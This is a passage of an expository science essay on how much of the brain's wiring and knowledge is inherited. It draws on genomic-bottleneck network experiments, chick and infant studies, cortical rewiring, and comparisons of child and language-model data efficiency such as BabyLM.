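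The genomes of animals with large brains must therefore contain rules for growing the wiring. A short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size. Nerve fibres find their targets partly by the molecules on the surfaces of other cells, and many brain regions repeat the same small circuit. Animals could still inherit a lot of wiring, as long as it is regular enough for a short set of rules to produce it.

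### Zador's case for inherited structure

Zador starts from the observation that children learn from far fewer labelled examples than AI systems do. One AI system that answered questions about pictures needed more than ten million, and a child would have to ask a question every second for months to get that many. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a powerful way of learning without labels. Zador thinks this is at most part of the answer, because many animals have almost no time to learn by any method. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hunt as soon as they hatch. He concludes that the genome specifies the circuits behind most animal behaviour, and that these circuits also allow animals to learn quickly later.

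He also explains why selection would favour this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally good, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Selection favours learning only when it leads to a higher final level, for instance where the surroundings change faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

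More speculatively, Zador suggests that the genomic bottleneck improves what animals inherit. A machine-learning model with too many adjustable numbers can overfit, meaning that it memorises accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new cases. Engineers prevent this by restricting the model (regularisation). A genome too small to record every circuit in detail may have a similar effect, by favouring rules that work in many places. The visual and auditory areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, do have quite similar wiring. Zador adds that one lungfish has a genome over 40 times as large as ours, so ours could have been larger, and its small size may be an advantage. This is weak evidence, since most of the lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences.

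None of this implies that engineers must be slow. Like Griffiths, Zador treats the training of a neural network as evolution and lifetime learning combined, and he thinks this artificial evolution may be much faster than natural evolution. But he also predicts that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match human abilities. In 2019 he could support this with the example of language and reasoning, where artificial networks were far behind a four-year-old. Language models have since made that example out of date, and their architecture draws little on the wiring of the cortex, although they learn from text that people wrote.

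### Small networks that generate large ones

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues then tested whether a short set of rules can produce a neural network that already has a skill. They used two networks. The large one does the task, and the small one represents the genome and generates the large network's weights. Every neuron in the large network has a label, such as a string of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it once for each pair fills in all the weights.

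To train the two networks, the team repeated these steps 500 times:

1. Train the large network on the task for a while by gradient descent.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones that the small network generates.

The small network has too few parameters to copy the weights exactly, so it has to capture regularities in them. The team then tested the large network with the generated weights and no further training. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on the two image tasks.

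| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits, smaller generator | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digits task, performance fell to chance, so the skill depended on the pattern of connections. From the start, a network with 3.3 million weights played the video game BeamRider almost as well as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

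On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level. Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks learned faster without starting better, probably because selection rewarded their performance after training, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues optimised performance before training. An inherited prior can therefore give an animal a head start, a better way of learning, or both. A test that records only how soon the animal masters a task can't distinguish between these.

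Transfer to new tasks had mixed results. With a generator trained on handwritten digits, the network learned to recognize pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The team suspected that the digits were too simple for the generator to learn anything general about images. A generator trained on photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. This was as good as copying all the original weights, although the generator had 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit came from the network's early layers, which respond to simple visual features. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

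Compression also seemed to prevent overfitting in a simulated cheetah that had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding upside down. With only 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran normally from its first attempt. In 50% stronger gravity, that cheetah adapted much faster than one that had inherited a full copy of trained weights.

### From artificial networks to brains

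These experiments show that a short description can generate a network that already has a skill. It is harder to say whether brains work this way. Team member Alexei Koulakov estimates in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* that describing the wiring of the human cortex would take about 280 terabytes, and that fitting it into the genome would require a 400,000-fold compression, which current technology can't match. The method might scale, since the labels lengthen only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, and ten billion neurons would need just 34 binary digits each. But this doesn't show that such a small generator could produce a working cortex. The ratios in the table also depend on how oversized the original networks were, since engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss.

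The training method is also unlike evolution. The small network learned by gradient descent from weights that the large network had acquired through experience, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic and say they chose it for efficiency.

Other experiments avoid part of this problem. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes 2022 work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities that neurons of one type connect to nearby neurons of another. The resulting networks could control movement without learning. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) used an evolved generator to wire simulated nervous systems, including one modelled on a fish, at every stage of growth. However, the experimenters decided in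 advance which groups of neurons could connect.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) used a similar generator for tasks that require memory, such as reporting whether the last n digits of a sequence contain an odd number of ones. The network added a copy of the same module each time n increased, and the generator produced the links between modules. The number of trained parameters stayed almost constant as the task grew harder, whereas training the links directly required a new set for each module. The generated links also withstood random damage better when modules were small. But this generator also learned by backpropagation, and with some random starting weights it took much longer to start improving.

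*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence for networks grown from a compact artificial genome over randomly wired ones. The grown wiring also affected performance more than later learning did. But the random sample contained only 65 competent networks, and the random networks' connection strengths followed a different distribution, which may explain part of the advantage.

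*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that an untrained model with the measured connections of a fruit fly's visual system could do several visual tasks. It did slightly but consistently better than versions with shuffled wiring of the same total length and a similar mix of long and short connections. Some shuffles that ignored these limits did better than the fly's own wiring. The results support Zador's view of insects and suggest that much of the benefit comes from the general layout rather than the exact connections. They don't show how much is built into a mammal's cortex at birth.

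### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in 2026) that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that its outputs at first help the animal no more than chance would, like those of a neural network with random weights, and become useful only as it learns. He includes the cortex, the cerebellum at the back of the brain, and the striatum beneath the cortex. In *Two subsystems*, he calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem works from birth and supplies innate reactions and drives. In mice, for instance, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away.

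On Byrnes's account, the genome gives the Learning Subsystem its learning rules, rules for turning what it has learned into signals, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. These are a prior, in the terms used here, so Byrnes is not describing a blank slate. He also allows for innate behaviour that depends on learning. For example, a bird might inherit the ability to recognise a good song and then learn by trial and error how to sing one.

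He cites several kinds of evidence:

- Newborns seem to rely on the brainstem. Blumberg and Adolph claimed in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.
- All parts of the cortex have a broadly similar structure, although they do jobs as different as vision, language and planning. This makes sense if they run much the same learning algorithm on different inputs.
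- Some circuits appear to mix their inputs at random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that combine incoming signals, and Byrnes doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify each one's connections. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the results have to learn what they mean.

Byrnes says he is confident in these assumptions mainly because they have helped him explain many other facts about the brain. That is hard for others to check. He also admits that experiments on newborns are difficult to interpret. A three-month-old has already been awake for four million seconds, and some learning may happen in the womb. Even when a behaviour is clearly innate, it can be hard to tell which part of the brain produces it.

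Byrnes objects that Zador's paper treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. The criticism is fair, because most of Zador's examples fit both views. Zador cites the mouse's defensive reaction to looming shapes, and Byrnes attributes that kind of reaction to the brainstem. Zador also cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any, but Byrnes could say that the brainstem supplies the preference and the cortex then learns individual faces. They use some of the same evidence. Zador takes the similarity between areas of the cortex as a sign that the genome stores general-purpose circuits, which is close to what Byrnes believes. Both argue from the small size of the genome. Zador concludes that it must contain wiring rules, and Byrnes concludes that some wiring must be random.

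Researchers disagree about whether the cortex contains any ready-made knowledge at birth. Byrnes thinks it does not, and names evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum as likely opponents. He is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

If Byrnes is right, engineers don't need to reproduce most of what an adult cortex contains, because a good learning algorithm would acquire it from experience. He expects such an algorithm to be much simpler than anything it learns, but says that understanding the brain's version could take from five to a hundred years. The innate drives might take more work than the algorithm. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone praises Byrnes's synthesis and suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific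 cost functions, which are measures of error that a learner tries to reduce. These would train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. An animal could then inherit a lot of information about what is worth learning even if its cortex starts empty.

### Whether a small genome leaves little to rebuild

The genome is 750 megabytes, smaller than many video games, and only part of it concerns the brain. People sometimes infer from this that engineers have little to rebuild. Much of the brain's wiring also doesn't need rebuilding. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that chance events during growth produce differences unpredictable from the genome, and an engineer has no reason to copy those.

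But a short description can be very hard to find. A one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible programs of that length. Suppose only one of them works. As with the hidden 20-bit string, the number of tests needed to find it depends on the feedback, even though the program's length stays the same. If each test shows only whether the whole program works, even 10⁴¹ tests, one for every operation in Cotra's evolution anchor, would have practically no chance of finding it. If each test gives the number of correct bits, 8,001 tests are enough. If each block of 20 bits can be tested separately as pass or fail, at most about 420 million tests are needed.

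The length of the search also depends on how many programs work. If one in a million of all one-kilobyte programs worked, finding one would take a million random tries on average. The length of the shortest working program therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of tries needed, and that limit is too high to be useful if the program is longer than a few dozen bits. Nobody knows how common good learning algorithms are among short programs, or how much reward a partly correct one would receive.

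The digits experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues shows this extra computation on a small scale. Their most accurate generator had only 1,973 parameters, but finding it took 500 rounds of training on 10,000 images each, or about 83 passes through the data. The large network could learn the task directly in about 20 passes. For the photographs, the search took 5,000 passes. In the deeper network used for that task, a random generator produced weights so poor that training couldn't start. To find a working generator, the team had to train the large network mostly on its own at first and phase the generator in gradually. As with Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks, the extra computation is worthwhile only if many learners use the result.

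A short description may also take a lot of work to carry out. Zador gives the example of a one-line rule for wiring a network: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. The rule would fit in any genome, but following it takes an enormous number of practice games. Similarly, if the genome mainly specifies a learning algorithm, the animal has to do a lot of the work during its lifetime.

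The genome also needs something to interpret it. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares it to the compressed core of a generative model, a type of AI model that can, for example, learn from many pictures of horses and then produce new ones. In this comparison, evolution compresses information into the genome, and the embryo decompresses it by growing. The embryo builds its own decoder as it grows, beginning with proteins already present in the egg. It also relies on physical processes that the genome doesn't have to describe, such as the folding of proteins and the tension of cell membranes. The comparison is a proposal, and Mitchell and Cheney list many open questions, including how much these physical processes contribute to development.

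A related result in computer science is that the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the programming language. Changing languages can add as much as the length of a translator between them. For the genome, the translator would have to do the work of a living cell. Nobody can compute a brain from the human genome, even though its sequence is public. Genes also encode the egg's proteins, so the genome does describe most of the cell's machinery, but only in a form that existing cells can use.

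Engineers could also benefit from their choice of programming language. They don't need a program that builds a body out of proteins, and what takes many genes to specify in living tissue might take a few lines of ordinary code. The size of the genome is therefore not a reliable estimate, high or low, of how long an engineer's program would have to be.

Engineers can also study finished brains. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) describes a generative model of small circuits from a mouse's visual cortex, and *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* does something similar for parts of the fruit fly's brain. The goal in both is a compact description of measured wiring. That description may differ from the one the genome uses, and it may reproduce how a circuit looks but miss what makes it work. If this approach succeeds, engineers could obtain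 good wiring rules with far less searching than evolution needed, but only because evolution had already found those rules.

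## Experiments on what animals and people know before they learn

One way to find out how much knowledge brains inherit is to observe what animals do before they have had a chance to learn. This is hard to do with human babies, who start learning long before most tests.

Controlled rearing avoids the problem because the experimenter chooses everything an animal sees or hears from birth. An animal that has never seen a face and still prefers faces can't have learned that preference by looking at faces. If two groups grow up seeing different things and later behave differently, the difference in what they saw is the likely cause.

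Researchers cannot ethically control everything a human baby sees, and young monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, which gives them something to look at and learn from. Wood and Wood (2015) argue in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that newly hatched chicks are better suited because they need no parental care and can explore at once. Chicks also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore find out what a chick recognises by recording where it stands, without training it.

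If a chick succeeds at something without relevant experience, it may have inherited the content, such as a rough template of a face. It may have inherited only a rule that lets it learn a lot from whatever it sees. Or it may have started learning in the egg. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, point out that waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina long before an animal opens its eyes. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Brains also strengthen connections according to when neurons fire, and simulated networks that combine this kind of rule with such waves develop priors useful for vision. If chicks learn this way, their genes would supply the waves and the rule, and their brains would learn the rest before hatching. Keeping eggs in the dark wouldn't prevent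 this, because the waves occur without light.

### Preferences for faces and living things

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks that had hatched in total darkness. The researchers filmed a walking hen and replaced her image with 13 points of light on her joints, so that only her movement remained. For each comparison, they put 95 to 100 chicks, one at a time, in a runway with a different animation at each end, and timed how long each chick stayed near each animation over six minutes. The chicks preferred the walking hen to the same points rotating as a rigid object, and to points moving at random. But they had no preference between the hen and a scrambled version, in which each point moved as before but in the wrong place. They also liked a walking cat, a potential predator,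 as much as the hen.

These chicks apparently had no inherited picture of how a hen moves. Vallortigara and colleagues think they look for semi-rigid motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart, like two points on the same part of a leg, while moving relative to the rest. A rule this broad could take up very little of the genome. It would still strongly affect what the chick learns, because the moving animal a newly hatched chick sees is usually its mother, and the chick then learns the details through imprinting.

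The chicks had not learned this preference from anything they saw, but it still depends on experience. Earlier work had found that such preferences need physical activity to develop, so each chick spent half an hour on a treadmill in a dark room before the test.

Faces attract chicks too. For *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) raised 40 chicks alone in blank white cages, so that they never saw a human face or another chick. On the second day, each chick could approach a picture of a woman's face or a scrambled picture with the same colours and a similar mix of coarse and fine detail. Twenty-nine went to the face first, and on average the chicks spent 71% of their choosing time near it. The team also showed such pictures to 13 human newborns, who spent 78% of their looking time on the face. The babies were one to five days old and had already seen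 faces, but the older ones showed no stronger preference. A review, *Face detection mechanisms*, cites reports of the same bias in babies within minutes of birth and in tortoises that had never seen a face.

A chick that prefers a human face can't have a very exact template for faces. Rosa Salva and colleagues favour a theory in which the template is little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background, and a separate system then learns the features of individuals.

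Experiments on monkeys are harder to reconcile. *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred them, whether human or monkey, and later preferred whichever kind they saw most. But in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that macaques raised without seeing faces looked more at hands and didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. So at least the cortical patches seem to need experience, as Byrnes would expect. His view that innate reactions come from outside the cortex also fits *Noncortical coding of biological motion in newborn chicks’ brain* (2024), in which Lorenzi, Nadalin and colleagues showed lifelike motion to chicks that had never seen anything before and found selective activity in part of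 the hypothalamus.

Researchers keep finding more such preferences. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) found in *A spontaneous gravity prior* that chicks hatched in the dark prefer things that move upward, which lifeless objects rarely do. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) found in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* that female chicks prefer two hens facing each other to two hens back to back, while males show no preference. However, *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports a failure to reproduce an earlier finding of this kind.

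### Recognising an object from new angles

Such preferences affect what a chick learns about, and other experiments have examined how it learns. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) kept chicks for their first week in chambers where the only object was a virtual one that rotated through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks could recognise it from angles they had never seen.

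In a 2015 experiment, Wood and Wood cut the input to three still images of the object, taken 15 degrees apart and shown at one per second. In the test, one screen showed the object from a range of angles, most of them new, and another showed an unfamiliar object. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the front, as the chick's own object had during the first week, so a chick that merely compared images would usually pick the wrong one. A model that compared the brightness of pixels was right for only 20% of the sets of views, and one that imitated the first stage of visual cortex was right for 28%. The ten chicks had 189 trials each and were right on 59% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. On the new views alone, five of the ten did better than chance.

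No chick could have inherited knowledge of that particular object. Those that succeeded must have had either a good learning rule or some general knowledge of how objects look when they turn. The experiment can't show which, or whether activity in the egg contributed. The chicks saw only three different images, but a week contains about 600,000 seconds, so they may have seen each image some 200,000 times. Their sample efficiency therefore looks remarkable only if one counts distinct images rather than every presentation.

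The learning also works only with some kinds of input. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) compared 11 chicks raised with a shaded, solid-looking object and 12 raised with one of two line drawings of such objects. All 11 in the first group recognised their object from new angles. The second group performed at chance overall, despite more than 100 hours with the drawings, and only four of the 12 beat chance individually. However, the six chicks raised with one of the drawings beat chance as a group. Earlier experiments found that chicks are also worse at recognising objects that move too fast or too jerkily. Chicks therefore seem to learn with a prior suited to natural objects, which have surfaces and usually move slowly and smoothly.

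Claims about inherited learning rules need as much checking as claims about inherited knowledge. Researchers had reported that newly hatched chicks learn which shapes tend to follow which in a sequence, an ability that could serve as a general foundation for learning. *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability* describes an attempt to reproduce this result with over 250 times as much data per chick. None of the chicks showed the ability, although they did learn to recognise the individual shapes.

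### Objects that go out of sight

Adults expect a hidden object to continue to exist (object permanence). Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks for four days with a single virtual object that was never hidden. They then showed the object moving behind one of two screens and staying there for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight chicks still went to the right place.

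Their next experiment tested whether experience could overturn this expectation. Four chicks grew up in a normal virtual world. For another four, an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, as if it had teleported. After thousands of these events, all eight chicks still went to the screen the object had gone behind. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence.

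This is the best evidence here for a fixed prior, but only four chicks saw the impossible events. A chick that walks to where it last saw its companion would behave the same way, whatever it had learned about where the object would reappear. All the chicks had also watched a visible object moving for four days before the test, and Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place have impaired object permanence. So the expectation needs some suitable experience after hatching, even if impossible events behind a screen don't affect it. If it is as rigid as they think, it also has a drawback, since chicks in the teleporting world kept looking in the wrong place.

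### Core knowledge in human infants

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that human infants start with a few narrow systems of "core knowledge". *Core knowledge*, her 2007 paper with Katherine Kinzler, lists systems for objects, agents, number and the geometry of one's surroundings, and suggests another for social partners. The object system, for example, leads infants to expect things to move as connected wholes along continuous paths, but contains nothing about cups or balls. Experiments on chicks lend some support to the idea that vertebrates share such systems. *Inexperienced newborn chicks use geometry to spontaneously reorient* reports that chicks can use the shape of an enclosure to find an object they have imprinted on, even if they have never been in a space with that kind of geometry.

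Young babies can't walk toward what interests them, so researchers time how long they look at it. Typically, a baby watches the same event repeatedly until it loses interest and looks for perhaps half as long as at first. The experimenter then shows two new events. If the baby looks longer at one of them, it presumably finds that one more novel or surprising. The psychologist Jean Piaget had observed that babies younger than eight or nine months don't search for hidden objects, and concluded that they lack object permanence. Looking times suggested that these younger babies might know more than they can act on.

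In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards, with no block, the babies looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one complete rod, as though they had assumed the rod continued behind the block. But when Alan Slater and colleagues tried this with newborns in 1990, the babies looked longer at the complete rod, as though they had seen two pieces. The ability therefore either matures or is learned in the first months, and looking times alone can't show which.

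Amanda Woodward (1998) tested what infants understand about agents. She showed them a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the new toy than when it reached to a new place for the old toy, which suggests that they cared about the goal more than the path. Karen Wynn (1992) tested what five-month-olds understand about number. She showed them a doll, hid it with a screen and added a second doll while they watched. When she removed the screen, they looked longer at one doll than at two. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks (2002) offered a simpler explanation, that babies sometimes look longer at what is familiar and these babies had just seen a single doll. Ann Wakeley, Susan Rivera and Jonas Langer (2000) could not reproduce Wynn's result.

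Most infant studies test a few dozen babies or fewer, so a group of laboratories called ManyBabies has begun to repeat well-known ones with many more. Its first project, with 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories, confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with them, but the effect was about half the size reported in earlier studies. A later project repeated a 2007 experiment in which nearly all the infants reached for a puppet-like character that had helped another up a hill, rather than one that had pushed it down. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could use the data from 567. Among those who saw the original scene, 49% chose the helper, which is what guessing would produce. This undermines the claim that babies judge others' conduct in their first year. The result doesn't weaken the findings about objects, which rely on different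 methods.

Even a result that replicates perfectly would not show that babies inherit the knowledge, because they have usually had months of ordinary experience before the test, which researchers cannot remove. The studies do rule out explanations that rely on skills babies acquire later, such as speech.

### What a game player brings to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much adults gain from what they already know, whether innate or learned. They built a simple game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked or worked, while keeping its underlying structure and shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

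| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
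| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All clues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. When all the clues were removed, people wandered almost at random. Many gave up, so the average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, the team trained an AI agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent learned by trial and error and started with no information about keys or ladders. It took about as long on every version except the one in which similar things no longer looked alike, where it needed nearly twice as many actions. Its type of network has a built-in prior about visual similarity.

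Priors about objects thus made people about 11 times faster, but they don't account for the whole difference between people and the agent. On an even simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million. At the same rate of play, 20 minutes is about 60,000 actions, so people without clues about objects finished the harder game with under a sixtieth of the actions the agent needed for the simpler one. Some of the remaining advantage may come from a better learning rule, but people also still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues turned the game on its side or reversed the arrow keys, players needed about three minutes instead of 1.8.

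The experiment can't show how much of this knowledge is inherited, though some of it, such as what a key is for, must be learned. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants have some notion of an object by two months, start grouping similar things at three to five months, and identify individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Removing the priors that children have earliest slowed players most. Selection might have built in the most general priors, or babies might learn them first because they constantly encounter examples. It can be hard to guess which priors are learned. People in many cultures match the made-up word "bouba" to rounded shapes and "kiki" to spiky ones, and WBHM's *Baby chicks link certain sounds with shapes, just like humans do* describes experiments in which chicks do the same.

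The game may also exaggerate how useful human priors are in general. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that people design much of their environment for other people, which makes human-like biases doubly useful there. A game designer puts a key near a locked door because players will know what to do with it. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, players went straight to a princess because they assumed she was the goal, and they missed hidden rewards. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

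### Cortex that takes on other work

If each area of the cortex inherited detailed knowledge for its own function, it should perform another area's function badly. Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested this by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that cells in the auditory cortex developed responses to lines at particular angles, and that cells responding to similar angles lay close together, as in visual cortex.

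Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur also tested what such ferrets could see. They rewired only one side of the brain and used the normal side to train the animals to go one way for a sound and the other for a light. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side alone, the ferrets usually responded as they would to a light, although their auditory cortex was processing it. This is strong evidence that different areas of cortex share much of their learning machinery, as Byrnes thinks. But the rewired areas had a less orderly map and the ferrets saw less sharply with them, so auditory cortex may start with some structure of its own. The signals also came from a normal retina, which had already processed them and had produced its own waves of activity before the ferrets opened their eyes.

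Comparable changes happen in people without surgery. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues (1996) found that visual cortex becomes active when people who have been blind from an early age read Braille. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) disrupted that part of the brain with magnetic pulses, early-blind readers made more errors, which suggests that the activity is not just a side effect of reading. Roy Hamilton and colleagues (2000) described a woman, blind from birth, who lost her ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, though she could still feel that the dots were there.

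Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that cases like these don't show cortex acquiring new functions. They think injury or deprivation strengthens inputs and abilities an area already has. An experiment by Lotfi Merabet and colleagues (2008) fits this explanation. After sighted volunteers spent five days blindfolded, their visual cortex responded to touch, and the effect was gone a day after the blindfolds came off. New long-distance wiring could hardly grow and vanish so quickly, so the connections probably already existed. An inherited layout with many latent connections would make the cortex flexible, but only within limits set by that layout.

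Reading is a clearer case of new content. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until a few generations ago, so natural selection has had no time to produce a brain circuit for reading. Yet literate adults have a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, and it is in much the same place whatever script they use. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and others who had learned only as adults. The patch responded more strongly to writing in better readers, including those who had learned late.

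The consistent location suggests that something present before children learn to read determines where the patch forms. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The researchers could predict where a child's patch would be at eight from the child's brain connections at five. By five, the children had spent years looking at things and talking, so experience may have partly shaped those connections.

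## Experiments on machines given little data or no human examples

Experimenters cannot remove what a child has inherited, but they can start a neural network from random weights and choose everything it learns from. If the network learns a task as well as a child or an animal does from the same experience, the task doesn't require much inherited knowledge. A worse result is harder to interpret. The cause may be the lack of inherited knowledge, but it may also be a worse learning rule, less computation, or less experience of other kinds.

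### How much language children and models receive

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of five. In a home where people talk little, the total may be only 6 million. A 20-year-old who reads a lot may have heard and read 400 million words. Frank compared these totals with language models' training sets of 500 billion to 3.6 trillion tokens and put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude.

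Training sets have grown since then. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts them at trillions of words. Many companies keep their figures secret, but Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, which is 450,000 times what a five-year-old in Frank's talkative home has heard and almost 70,000 times what the 20-year-old reader has taken in.

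These ratios exaggerate how inefficient the models are, because a model trained on trillions of words can write software and answer legal questions in dozens of languages, which no five-year-old can do. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to do something a child can do. Frank's example is learning a new board game at school, which even children who have heard little language can do. He wrote in 2023 that models trained on about as many words as a human encounters couldn't learn new tasks from a description or a few examples (in-context learning).

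*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the parts of a network required for in-context learning develop only after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 30 to 60 times the number of words a five-year-old has heard in a talkative home, and 300 to 600 times the number in a quiet one. The difference is thousands of times smaller than the comparison with Qwen3 suggests. The real gap may be larger, because these parts mainly continue patterns from earlier in the text, and learning a board game takes more than that.

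Frank offers several explanations for the gap. Children may inherit some knowledge of objects and people, or brain wiring that helps them learn it quickly. They also see and touch the things that people talk about, and adults simplify their speech and respond to what a child says. Researchers may give children easier tests and more help. Only the inherited knowledge and wiring come from natural selection, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much selection contributes.

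### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from a human amount of text. The organisers started it because children acquire language from less than 100 million words, while language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more and still do worse than people on many tests (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track, or 100 million in another. They may use the organisers' collection of children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and speech to children, or choose their own text. Since 2025 the rules have also limited how many times a model can go through the text, usually to ten.

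BLiMP tests whether the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence when two sentences differ only slightly. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, entity tracking tests whether the model can correctly predict what is in a box after someone has moved things around, and GlobalPIQA tests everyday physical common sense. GLUE is a set of tasks that tests comprehension after some extra training on each task. Other tests measure how closely the model matches people's reading times and the order in which children learn words.

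In 2025 no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. The best GPT-BERT model averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry averaged 58.4. With 10 million words, a new entry beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on vastly more text. But all the models scored below people on GLUE. Charpentier and colleagues describe a separate test of conversational norms, such as saying as much as the listener needs, on which models of this size did worse than children.

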